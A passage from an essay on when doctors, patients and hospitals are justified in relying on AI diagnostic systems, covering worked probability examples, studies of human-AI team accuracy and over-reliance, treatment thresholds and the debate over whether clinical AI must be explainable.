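So it makes more sense to ask whether a system is an authority on a particular question than on medicine as a whole. A specialist on the phone may also realise that the junior doctor has asked the wrong question. She might respond to a report of fever and low blood pressure by asking which drugs the patient has started. A sepsis classifier cannot do this. A language model may be able to, but a good record of answering questions does not show that it notices when a question is the wrong one, so the hospital would have to test that separately.

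### Working through a disagreement

Suppose a doctor is right about 80 per cent of patients and a system about 90 per cent. The question is whether a patient has sepsis, half of the patients have it, and each of them is equally accurate about patients with and without it. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. For 1,000 patients:

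| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Out of 1,000 patients, the professional and the system disagree about 260. The system is right about 180 of those, so when they disagree, the probability that it is right is about 69 per cent. They agree about the other 740 patients and are right about 720 of them, or about 97 per cent.

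A doctor who follows Zagzebski's view and always adopts the system's answer will reach the right answer for 900 patients. One who weighs both opinions will reach the same answers, because the system's answer is more likely to be right whenever the two opinions differ. The track-record argument is therefore correct here about which answer to accept. But the first doctor would be 90 per cent confident every time, while the second would be 97 per cent confident about some patients and 69 per cent about others. That difference could matter a great deal if the next step were an operation.

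The result also depends on how common sepsis is. If only 10 per cent of the patients had it, the system would flag 90 patients who the doctor thought did not have sepsis, and only 18 of those 90 would have it. She would be right to doubt these flags even though the system is more accurate than she is.

Shared errors change the figures in a less obvious way. The doctor and the system may both be misled by the same mislabelled blood sample, for instance. If we return to even odds and keep their accuracies at 80 and 90 per cent, the figures depend on how many of the 1,000 patients both get wrong:

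| Both wrong | They disagree | System right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 67% | 100% |
| 20 (independent errors) | 260 | 69% | 97% |
| 80 | 140 | 86% | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 89% |

If s is the share of patients about whom the doctor and the system are both wrong, the probability that the system is right when they disagree is (0.2 − s) ÷ (0.3 − 2s). As more of their errors coincide, the doctor catches fewer of the system's mistakes, so her disagreement is less reason to doubt the system and her agreement is less reason to believe it.

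A fact that only the doctor knows can reverse the result. With independent errors, the odds that the system is right in a disagreement are 180 to 80, or 9 to 4. Suppose the system diagnoses sepsis and the doctor diagnoses a drug reaction. The patient's wife then tells her that he had the same symptoms last year after taking a medicine he restarted yesterday. If such a history is three times as common among similar patients without sepsis as among those with it, the odds become 9 to 12, and the probability that the system is right falls to about 43 per cent. Any new fact that favours the doctor's answer by a factor of more than 2.25 would make it more probable than the system's.

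The fact has to be new to her as well as to the system. If she suspected a drug reaction because of what the wife had said, she has already used the story to form her opinion and cannot count it again. Her usual accuracy of 80 per cent may then understate her accuracy when she has information the system lacks. The hospital could find out by recording who was right in past disagreements of this kind, and it would then not have to assume that errors are independent. Some cases would remain unclear, because antibiotics may cure an infection before anyone confirms it.

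### Justified but without understanding

The junior doctor may be justified in accepting the model's diagnosis without understanding why it is true, if he has good evidence that the model is reliable and knows of no relevant information that the model lacked. The same applies to someone who accepts a machine-checked proof. Accepting conclusions in this way is normal in any field where people divide the work, and it often does no harm.

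The lack of understanding matters more when circumstances change. If the patient's blood pressure recovers an hour later, a doctor who understood the diagnosis would know whether to reconsider it. The junior doctor would have to consult the model again and hope that someone had entered the new reading. He would also struggle to answer the patient's questions about the treatment. A specialist can share her understanding if he asks, but if a model writes an explanation, he may be unable to tell whether it is good. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do. A doctor with this illusion might not realise when to ask for help.

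Frequent deference may also weaken the skills doctors need to recognise when they should not defer. Lange argues that his account reduces this danger because users must stay alert to bias, unsuitable cases and missing information. But telling doctors to stay alert does not give them practice in diagnosis. If a doctor's accuracy fell from 80 to 60 per cent while the system's stayed at 90, and their errors remained independent, the system would be right in about 86 per cent of their disagreements instead of 69. She would then have more reason to defer, and deferring would give her even less practice. Doctors could keep some practice by writing down their own diagnosis before looking at the system's, which would also stop its answer from influencing theirs.

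## Do people who are shown explanations decide better?

Suppose again that a doctor is wrong about 20 per cent of patients and a system is wrong about 10 per cent. If the doctor sees the system's diagnosis before she decides, and her error rate falls to 14 per cent, she does better than before, but the hospital would have made fewer mistakes by using the system's diagnoses unchanged.

The result that researchers usually hope for is complementarity, in which a person and a system together do better than either does alone. Ferrario and colleagues define it with an inequality. If L is the error rate on a set of cases, a team achieves complementarity when

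L(team) < min{L(human), L(system)}

The AI alone is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so a team that is wrong 14 per cent of the time does better than the doctor but worse than the AI. Researchers use the term "augmentation" for a team that does better than the human alone.

Complementarity is difficult even for a doctor who weighs evidence perfectly. If half the patients have sepsis and her errors are independent of the system's, the two disagree about 260 of every 1,000 patients, and the system is right about 180 of those. If she knows only the two answers, she can therefore do no better than follow the system. To make fewer mistakes than it does, she has to identify some of the 80 patients about whom she is right and it is wrong. An explanation could help her do that if it looked worse when the system was wrong.

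### Results on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the system alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance differently, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

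The losses came from decision tasks (g = −0.27), in which people choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether to treat a patient or interview an applicant. Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed an average gain (g = 0.19). That estimate rests on only 34 results and could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

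Teams beat both members when the person alone was better than the system (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system when the system alone was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the system 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the system again 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice about it. Working with the system improved people's accuracy more when it was better than they were (by 14 percentage points on the hotel reviews, against 9 on the birds), but they would have done better still by adopting its answers unchanged.

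Neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers should give less attention to both, and more to dividing the work so that the system does only the parts it does better than people. Only three of the experiments had divided the work this way.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 54 experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked small samples of the agents' work themselves, and they warn that the agents may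 have missed studies or misread them.

This time, people gained more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But this compares different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks and models, and the researchers treat it as exploratory. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so if a system is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results, even if they also follow more of its bad advice. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results by both standards.

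### Heat maps and biased software

Explanations might add little when an AI's advice is good but still be valuable when the advice is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They worked on two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw explanations in the form of heat maps of the chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time.

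| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment does not rule out a useful effect. But even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done better without the biased model than with both the model and its heat maps.

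The maps did show signs of the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model rated anyone aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia, and its maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To benefit from the map, a clinician had to notice that the coloured area was bone, realise that thin bones indicate age, and conclude that the model was diagnosing pneumonia from the patient's age. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

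Heat maps have also helped people little beyond what good AI advice already does. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The further gain from the heat map was not significant. The same review reports that 118 non-experts preferred counterfactual explanations to two other kinds and felt they understood them better, but this finding is about satisfaction, not accuracy.

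Even specialists can over-rely on advice, which means following it when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product a good reputation, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less often or in more obvious ways.

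### Doctors with language models

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which doctors don't have to decode as they would a heat map. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an early trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half of them could consult a language model as well as their usual sources. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored about 92 per cent, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI. The marks were for setting out the reasoning as well as for the diagnosis, so some of the gap may reflect how much the model wrote, but the doctors still gained almost nothing from access to a source that scored far better than they did.

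Results from 2026 are better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 doctors answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Some of that gain may come from considering each question twice. Doctors who were initially wrong switched to the model's correct answer 64 per cent of the time, and those who were initially right kept their answer 65 per cent of the time when the model was wrong.

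Those averages combine advice with and without a supporting citation. The citations made doctors more willing to change their minds but no better at judging when they should. Doctors adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 34 per cent when it didn't, but they resisted incorrect advice only 35 per cent of the time with a citation, compared with 92 per cent without one.

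Whether that does any good depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree. Suppose these rates applied to the doctor and system in the opening example, who are both right about 720 patients in 1,000:

| The doctor's behaviour | Correct advice adopted | Own correct answer kept | Patients she is right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| As without citations | 61 of 180 | 74 of 80 | 855 |
| As with citations | 139 of 180 | 28 of 80 | 887 |
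| Always follows the system | 180 of 180 | 0 of 80 | 900 |

Citations would improve her results here, though she would still do worse than if she followed the system blindly. But if only 10 per cent of patients had sepsis, just 18 of the 90 patients whom the system flagged and she did not would have it. With these rates, she would judge about 72 of the 90 correctly without citations and only 39 with them. Citations that work in this way help only if the system is right in more than 57 per cent of the disagreements, and they do harm if it is right less often than that.

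The citations alone may not have caused the difference, because a model may find sources more easily for some questions than for others. But the pattern is what one would expect if doctors treated a reference as a mark of quality without looking it up. Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of people who get one of Google's AI summaries click a link to check it.

Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument about chains of thought, with no experiment of their own. A model that writes "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" sounds like a person deliberating. They call this resemblance a vehicle for deference and not its driver. It makes a model seem like something that could take over a judgement, but people will hand the judgement over only if they also think the model is more competent than they are. Similarly, people don't ask someone to calculate a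 dose just because that person can think. Lack and colleagues therefore do not claim that a visible chain of thought necessarily increases deference.

They conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models for reasons, which goes further than their argument supports. If the text only makes deference possible, somebody has to measure how often it misleads doctors and how often it helps them catch a mistake. A specialist who reads that a patient's lactate has doubled can check that against the chart, but she couldn't if the model gave only its diagnosis.

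*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) also found that a model's confidence in its chain of thought was unrelated to its accuracy. The researchers infer that showing this reasoning to doctors is unlikely to improve diagnosis, but they did not test this. They had withheld the reasoning from the clinic's doctors, largely because it was too long to read before seeing a patient, and its length may be a more serious obstacle than its content.

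### Sepsis decisions in intensive care

Accuracy scores don't show how doctors reason when they use AI support. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive care teams on their rounds and then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four complicated sepsis cases. Each doctor had AI support for three of the cases. The displays drew on the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database and showed different kinds of information, such as unusual features of the case, a predicted risk, what other doctors had done, or a recommended treatment.

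Merely mentioning a treatment made doctors more likely to consider it. One patient, a man in his seventies, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. Every display for his case mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them.

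One of the displays listed the ways in which the patient resembled similar patients, much like an ordinary feature explanation. The researchers saw no sign that it influenced the doctors, but a list of the patient's unusual features did influence them. For one woman, this list flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, although her latest scan showed no such disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked for further evidence, decided that the old problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. The flag was useful because it prompted them to check her chart, even though their conclusion went against what it had seemed to suggest.

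Other influences were more worrying. One doctor reconsidered his plan when he learned that almost nobody had done the same for similar patients, but an unusual treatment may be right for an unusual patient. Another chose diuretics because similar patients who got them had done better. Their doctors may have given diuretics mainly to people who were already recovering, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the drug's effect. The low risk score of pneumonia patients with asthma is misleading in the same way. But many of the doctors rejected recommendations that they thought dangerous, and one thought of a possible diagnosis while working out why the recommendation was wrong.

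The study had only five or six doctors for each combination of case and display. It is good evidence that what a screen shows can change a doctor's reasoning, but it did not measure whether the doctors' decisions were right, so it gives no evidence that patients would have been better off.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations can make people less likely to follow bad advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. When a maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people who saw explanations followed wrong answers less often. The effect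 was weaker when explanations were harder to follow. Offering a bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

A route through a maze is an ideal explanation for checking an answer, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it runs into a wall. Checking the route takes much less effort than solving the maze, and it reveals any wrong answer. Heat maps don't reveal errors this way, since a clinician may stare at a highlighted rib without learning whether the diagnosis is wrong. Citations could make a diagnosis checkable, but only for a doctor with time to read the paper. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in medicine, users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

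Medical software could make its explanations easier to check, as they were in the maze, by displaying claims that a doctor can verify in seconds. For example, it could display "Lactate has doubled since this morning" and let the doctor click to see both readings. But accurate readings don't confirm a diagnosis the way a complete route confirms the solution to a maze, so even the best explanations of this kind will leave some errors undetected. The flag about the woman's heart valve worked partly because the doctors already knew what to look for next.

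### Can patients and managers rely on the team?

The patient receives a diagnosis that the doctor and the software produced together. Unlike the doctor, he usually sees neither the software's output nor how she used it. According to Ferrario and colleagues, whether he is justified in accepting the diagnosis depends on the reliability of the interaction between doctor and software, including the protocol they follow, such as whether the doctor writes down her own opinion first.

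Ferrario and colleagues treat past complementarity as evidence that such an interaction is reliable. If the team has repeatedly made fewer errors than either member, the interaction must be correcting some of their mistakes. They count this as one indicator among many, along with the kinds Durán lists, and say it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who simply passes on the answers of software that never errs would be perfectly reliable, even though the team can't improve on the software. Complementarity is also relative, so a team can achieve it and still perform badly. If a doctor is wrong 45 per cent of the time and the software is wrong 42 per cent of the time, a team that is wrong 40 per cent of the time achieves complementarity but still errs more often than any patient should accept.

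Two of their invented cases show that a person and an AI system can do well together on one indicator and poorly on another. Jack, a mathematics student, uses an unreliable free chatbot, but he and the chatbot regularly catch each other's mistakes. A classmate who copies Jack's homework has only a weak reason to accept the answers, because nobody has validated the chatbot for mathematics. Clarice, a forensic examiner, compares voices using well-tested software. She and the software nearly always agree, so combining them brings little improvement, but a court has good reason to accept their findings because the laboratory follows strict procedures.

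Clarice's case also raises the matter of cost. Ferrario and colleagues subtract it from the gain:

net gain = min{L(human), L(system)} − L(team) − λc

Here c is the amount of resources the interaction uses, such as staff hours, and λ is the reduction in error that the institution demands for each unit of c. Suppose a second look at the software's answers takes a doctor five minutes per patient and lowers the error rate from 10 to 9 per cent. For 1,000 patients, the doctor would spend about 83 hours to prevent ten errors. A hospital might well think this worthwhile for cancer diagnoses but not for minor rashes.

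Complementarity does more to justify the hospital's choice of procedure than the patient's belief in the diagnosis. To find out whether a team achieves it, the hospital must first measure the team's error rate, which is what the patient needs to know. If that rate is 9 per cent, learning that the software alone was wrong 10 per cent of the time gives him no further reason to believe the diagnosis, though it does give him a reason to want the doctor involved. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that a team which visibly corrects mistakes is more likely to stay reliable when conditions change, which is plausible but would need its own evidence.

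A good overall rate may also be misleading for a particular patient, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a hospital's software is biased about older people, like one of the models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, and these are the numbers of wrong diagnoses:

| Patients | Doctor alone | Software alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 under 80 | 180 | 110 | 90 |
| 100 aged 80 or over | 20 | 50 | 35 |
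| All 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 125 |

The team achieves complementarity across all patients. But an 82-year-old would have a 35 per cent chance of a wrong diagnosis from the team, compared with 20 per cent from the doctor alone. The hospital would discover this only if it counted wrong diagnoses among older patients separately.

Ferrario and colleagues also argue that a team can be reliable even if its software is not, because poor advice may prompt closer scrutiny. This seems to happen with Jack, who expects mistakes. It did not happen often enough with the radiologists, who had seen ten good suggestions in a row before the bad ones began. Reviewing the software's output is a safeguard only when users know it needs reviewing and are able to do it.

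Few patients could cite complementarity as a reason to believe a diagnosis, because in both of Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews the average human-AI team did worse than the better of the two alone. There is much more evidence for augmentation, so a patient whose alternative is the same doctor without the software often has a reason to welcome it, as long as the software is good and suits patients like him. These findings are averages over many tasks and systems, and results varied widely. Most of the medical experiments also used written cases rather than patients on a ward. A hospital that wants to give its patients better grounds would have to record the doctor's initial diagnosis, the software's output, their joint answer and what the patient turned out to have, and collect new records after a major software update.

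The manager is in a worse position. Suppose a recruiter uses the ranking software to draw up the shortlist, and the manager wants to know whether to accept it. He can find out how the people he hired performed, but not how the woman ranked 112th would have done. Without outcomes for rejected applicants, he cannot calculate the error rate of the recruiter, the software or the two together.

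## When does a justified belief justify a clinical decision?

Suppose reliable software reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of late-onset sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to prevent the infection. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because they think the side effects are worth risking only once the baby is clearly infected. The first group will treat some babies who would never have fallen ill, and the second will fail to prevent some infections. Durán and Jongsma point out that both groups are putting safety first and that the same output supports both decisions. They conclude that a justified belief in a system's output is necessary but not sufficient to justify a treatment.

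### The treatment threshold

Medical decision theory has a simple formula for what else is needed. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treating the patient is better than not treating him if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is equivalent to

p > H ÷ (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. It is 50 per cent if the benefit of treating a patient who needs treatment equals the harm of treating one who doesn't. The threshold falls as the benefit increases relative to the harm.

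Suppose that the drug for the disease can damage hearing, and that the classifier whose flags were right about 15.5 per cent of the time flags both a retired accountant and a violinist. The accountant might judge that the benefit of needed treatment is nine times as great as the harm of needless treatment. The violinist, who has more to lose, might judge that it is only three times as great.

| | Accountant (B = 9H) | Violinist (B = 3H) |
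|---|---|---|
| Treatment threshold | 10% | 25% |
| Right decision at 15.5% | Treat | Don't treat |
| Effect of treating 116 such patients, 18 of them ill | Gain of 64H | Loss of 44H |

The doctor has the same output and the same justified confidence in both cases, but the right decision depends on each patient's values. The flag still matters, because without it each patient would have a 2 per cent chance of being ill, which is below both thresholds. It therefore changes the right decision for the accountant but not for the violinist. The doctor doesn't need a precise probability, since any figure between 10 and 25 per cent would lead to the same two decisions.

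The accountant's case also shows that Durán and Jongsma require too much when they say that a doctor needs reliable knowledge that a treatment is likely to benefit the patient. The accountant is probably healthy, so the drug will probably do him no good, but his doctor is right to prescribe it. She needs a justified estimate of how likely he is to be ill, but she doesn't have to believe that he is.

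The formula compares treating now with never treating, but the baby's doctors can also wait. If waiting would reveal which babies are infected, the doctors should replace B with the part of the benefit lost through the delay. Suppose that B is nine times H and that treatment at the first symptoms still gives three quarters of the benefit. The threshold for treating at once then rises from 10 per cent to about 31. If late treatment gives only a quarter of the benefit, the threshold is about 13 per cent. The two groups of doctors may therefore disagree about how quickly the infection does damage, which medical research could answer. Deciding whether to act on an output that one believes thus depends on further factual beliefs as well as values.

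Values other than the patient's may also count. Needless antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread, and a patient who thinks only of his own health will leave that out of H.

### Values inside the output

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a commentary on Durán and Jongsma's article, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) agree that beliefs and actions need different justifications but doubt that the two are always easy to separate in medicine. A diagnostic algorithm may look purely factual while containing assumptions about what counts as a healthy or normal body.

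In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) describe the current international definition of sepsis in children, which requires a confirmed or suspected infection and a score of at least two on a scale of organ dysfunction. In practice, "suspected infection" means that a doctor has ordered a microbiological test. Doctors order too many of these tests, and Sokol and colleagues think this probably leads to overdiagnosis and unnecessary antibiotics. Software trained on such diagnoses would partly learn when doctors consider a test worthwhile, a judgment that depends on how they weigh a missed infection against an unnecessary test.

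A flag involves a further value judgement, because somebody has to choose the score at which it appears. If a vendor flags everyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of disease, and the hospital treats everyone with a flag, the vendor has in effect chosen the accountant's threshold for the violinist too. Developers can avoid this by displaying the probability instead. The definition of the disease still contains value judgements, but doctors can examine it because it is public, even when the network is opaque. The distinction between justified beliefs and justified decisions therefore still holds, though a doctor can't assume that everything on the screen is free of value judgements.

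Systems that recommend treatments are harder to deal with. Véliz and colleagues imagine a patient and a doctor who receive an opaque recommendation for a course of chemotherapy. They can't tell what it assumes about how much pain the patient would tolerate or how much she wants a longer life. Durán and Jongsma blame this problem on the lack of choice, not the opacity. They would have such a system rank several suitable treatments and list their risks and side effects, so that the patient can choose. This would help, but somebody would still have to decide which treatments were suitable enough to include and how to rank them.

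*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people implicitly adopt reliabilism about machine learning, but that reliabilism cannot justify using a model when that use needs a moral justification. In those cases, institutions should surround the outputs with a moral "wrapper" of robust human processes. For the premature baby, the wrapper might be a protocol that sets the level of risk at which to treat and requires a conversation with the parents and a review of the results. Such a process is only as good as the reasons behind it, so a doctor who approves every flag without thinking adds no justification.

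### Acting on what works

A doctor may also need to know how a system reached its output before she can justify acting on it. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications from a May 2024 search that argue for or against this requirement. They found no consensus and no trend towards either side over time. One camp they describe follows Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice). The other follows the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy first.

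In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) thinks that medicine often cannot meet the demand that experts justify their recommendations by connecting them to causal knowledge and to the principles of their field. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone understood how it worked, and they still understand only roughly how lithium stabilises mood. They are justified in prescribing these drugs because rigorous tests have shown that they help. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London says that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. He adds that preferring less accurate systems harms patients, since a less sensitive test misses more people who are ill.

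Berman Chan objects that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which factors went into her own decision. If her patient's age or ethnicity were very rare among the people in the trials, she could take that into account. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can do the same with a black box by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. This is a good reply if the developers publish the data she needs. But she can compare patients only on recorded features, and a model may depend on an unrecorded one, such as how a patient stood for an X-ray.

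A more serious weakness in the comparison with lithium is that drug trials and accuracy tests provide different kinds of evidence. A drug trial shows that people who took lithium did better than people who didn't. A test of a classifier's accuracy shows that its outputs usually match the correct labels, which is a reason to believe them, but it doesn't show that patients do better when doctors act on them. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen similarly notes that doctors don't respond to an algorithm's output as they do to their own judgement, so better accuracy may not lead to better health. London's argument can justify acting on a black box only if someone has tested what happens to patients when doctors do so.

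### Must the doctor be able to explain it?

Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that good care requires more than a treatment that works. His "Core Claim" is that doctors can treat patients effectively, and with respect for their dignity and autonomy, only if they can explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. A patient who receives bad news may refuse to believe it, and a doctor who can explain the diagnosis has a better chance of persuading him to accept treatment. A patient is also more likely to keep taking a drug with unpleasant side effects if he knows why he is taking it, and the doctor may need to know roughly how the drug works to relieve those effects without undermining the treatment.

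Chan allows two exceptions. Doctors may use a black box when a patient's situation is so desperate that the likely benefits clearly outweigh the loss to care. They may also use one as a "co-pilot", the way a writer uses a spellchecker. The black box might suggest a disease the doctor had not considered, which she could then confirm from her own knowledge. Chan thinks she shouldn't use a suggestion she can't confirm.

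His argument is strongest when nobody can give any reason for the diagnosis. But a doctor can often explain a diagnosis without explaining the software. If a black box prompts her to order a blood culture and bacteria grow in it, she can show the patient the result. Blackman and Veerapen also compare unexplained outputs with idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and with diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out the alternatives. Patients consent to treatment in these cases too. The comparison only partly works, because a doctor who diagnoses an idiopathic disease can usually say which findings led her to the diagnosis, even if she can't say what caused the disease.

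Chan's advice about disagreement is harder to defend. He thinks a doctor who still disagrees with the software after consulting a colleague may follow her own judgement, partly because she can then explain her decision. In the earlier example of a doctor and a more accurate system, the system was right in 69 per cent of their disagreements. If that figure still held after the colleague's advice, she could explain every diagnosis to her patients, but she would be wrong in most of the disagreements. Chan also suggests telling the patient about the disagreement and letting him decide. This is the better option if she also tells him how often she and the software have been right in such cases.

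In *The Deception of Certainty*, Funer (2022) takes a position between London's and Chan's. He thinks accuracy is often enough, but that for some medical decisions, perhaps most, doctors also need to know how an outcome came about. How much they need to know depends on the decision.

Funer starts from the "deliberative model" of the doctor-patient relationship, in which the doctor informs the patient, helps him work out which values are at stake and may recommend some of them over others. His example is a patient who has heard that a Covid vaccine can very rarely cause dangerous blood clots. Some patients are satisfied once they know the probability, but others want to know what it means for them, and then the doctor has to relate figures about large groups to one person's history. Funer holds that expertise enables a doctor to give advice, but that she has the right to give it only if the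 patient could question her reasoning. If she relies on an opaque recommendation, she can't answer the patient's questions about the reasoning behind it.

A supporter of London could reply that patients rarely follow the medical details. As Funer says, they can judge an expert by general criteria, such as whether she has evidence and is consistent. A patient can apply these to software by asking who tested it, on whom and with what results. The answers give him a reason to rely on the software in general, but they don't settle questions about his own case, such as whether an earlier blood clot makes the vaccine riskier for him.

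The treatment threshold suggests why the depth of insight a doctor needs should vary from case to case. Suppose a patient has a 90 per cent chance of a bacterial infection that could kill him. Treatment is right unless he thinks needless antibiotics would be more than nine times as bad as needed ones would be good, and hardly anyone thinks that. The doctor needs little beyond a reliable probability and a note of his allergies. If the probability is 15.5 per cent, the decision may depend on his priorities or on how he differs from other flagged patients, so she has a much stronger reason to find out what the probability is based on.

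### What does the patient need to understand?

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) compares two views on when doctors may use opaque outputs. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed the safety and reliability tests required of drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor must also have an explanation of why the system produced the output. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions but argues that it isn't for shared decisions.

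In shared decision-making, doctor and patient consider the best available evidence together, and the doctor helps the patient form preferences about the options. Holm sees this as part of evidence-based medicine, which combines research findings with clinical expertise and the patient's values. He borrows an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. The system lists the side effects but doesn't explain why this operation is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm thinks the doctor can't properly discuss the choice with her on that basis, even if the system is very accurate.

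He also argues that no output, however accurate, can determine a treatment, because deciding what to do requires value judgments as well as facts. For example, a patient may reject a treatment because it would stop her doing something she values greatly, or because of her religion.

This second argument is convincing, but it doesn't support the Explanation View. Hannah's values concern what each treatment would do to her life, and she won't learn that from an account of how the software weighted its inputs. The woman with breast cancer needs to know how likely the cancer is to return after each type of operation, and how certain those figures are. Holm could reply that an explanation would help her doctor spot a mistake, such as a recommendation based on an incorrect family history. That is a good reason to want an explanation, but the explanation would help to check the facts, not to fit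 the treatment to her values.

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, go further and argue that transparency provides the wrong kind of information. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live the six months until her granddaughter is born. An algorithm that maximises quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, but can't provide an explanation. Her doctor, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy, but he passes on the algorithm's recommendation because it gets better results on average than doctors.

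QALYs multiply the length of a life by its quality, so a year in full health counts as one. Suppose Alice would live for three months with palliative care at 80 per cent of full quality, which is 0.2 QALYs, or for seven months with chemotherapy at 30 per cent, which is 0.175. The algorithm would be right to recommend palliative care, given its aim, but Alice would then miss the birth.

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a medical decision should fit the patient's values and that she should be able to see why it does. Good evidence that it fits isn't enough. They describe a doctor who tells his patient, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years", and picks a treatment without discussing it. He is right about what she wants, and she has good reason to think so, but he has still made a decision about her body that was hers to make. This case separates a third kind of justification,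 which they call interpersonal, from the epistemic and practical kinds. Interpersonal justification means giving another person reasons she can assess for herself.

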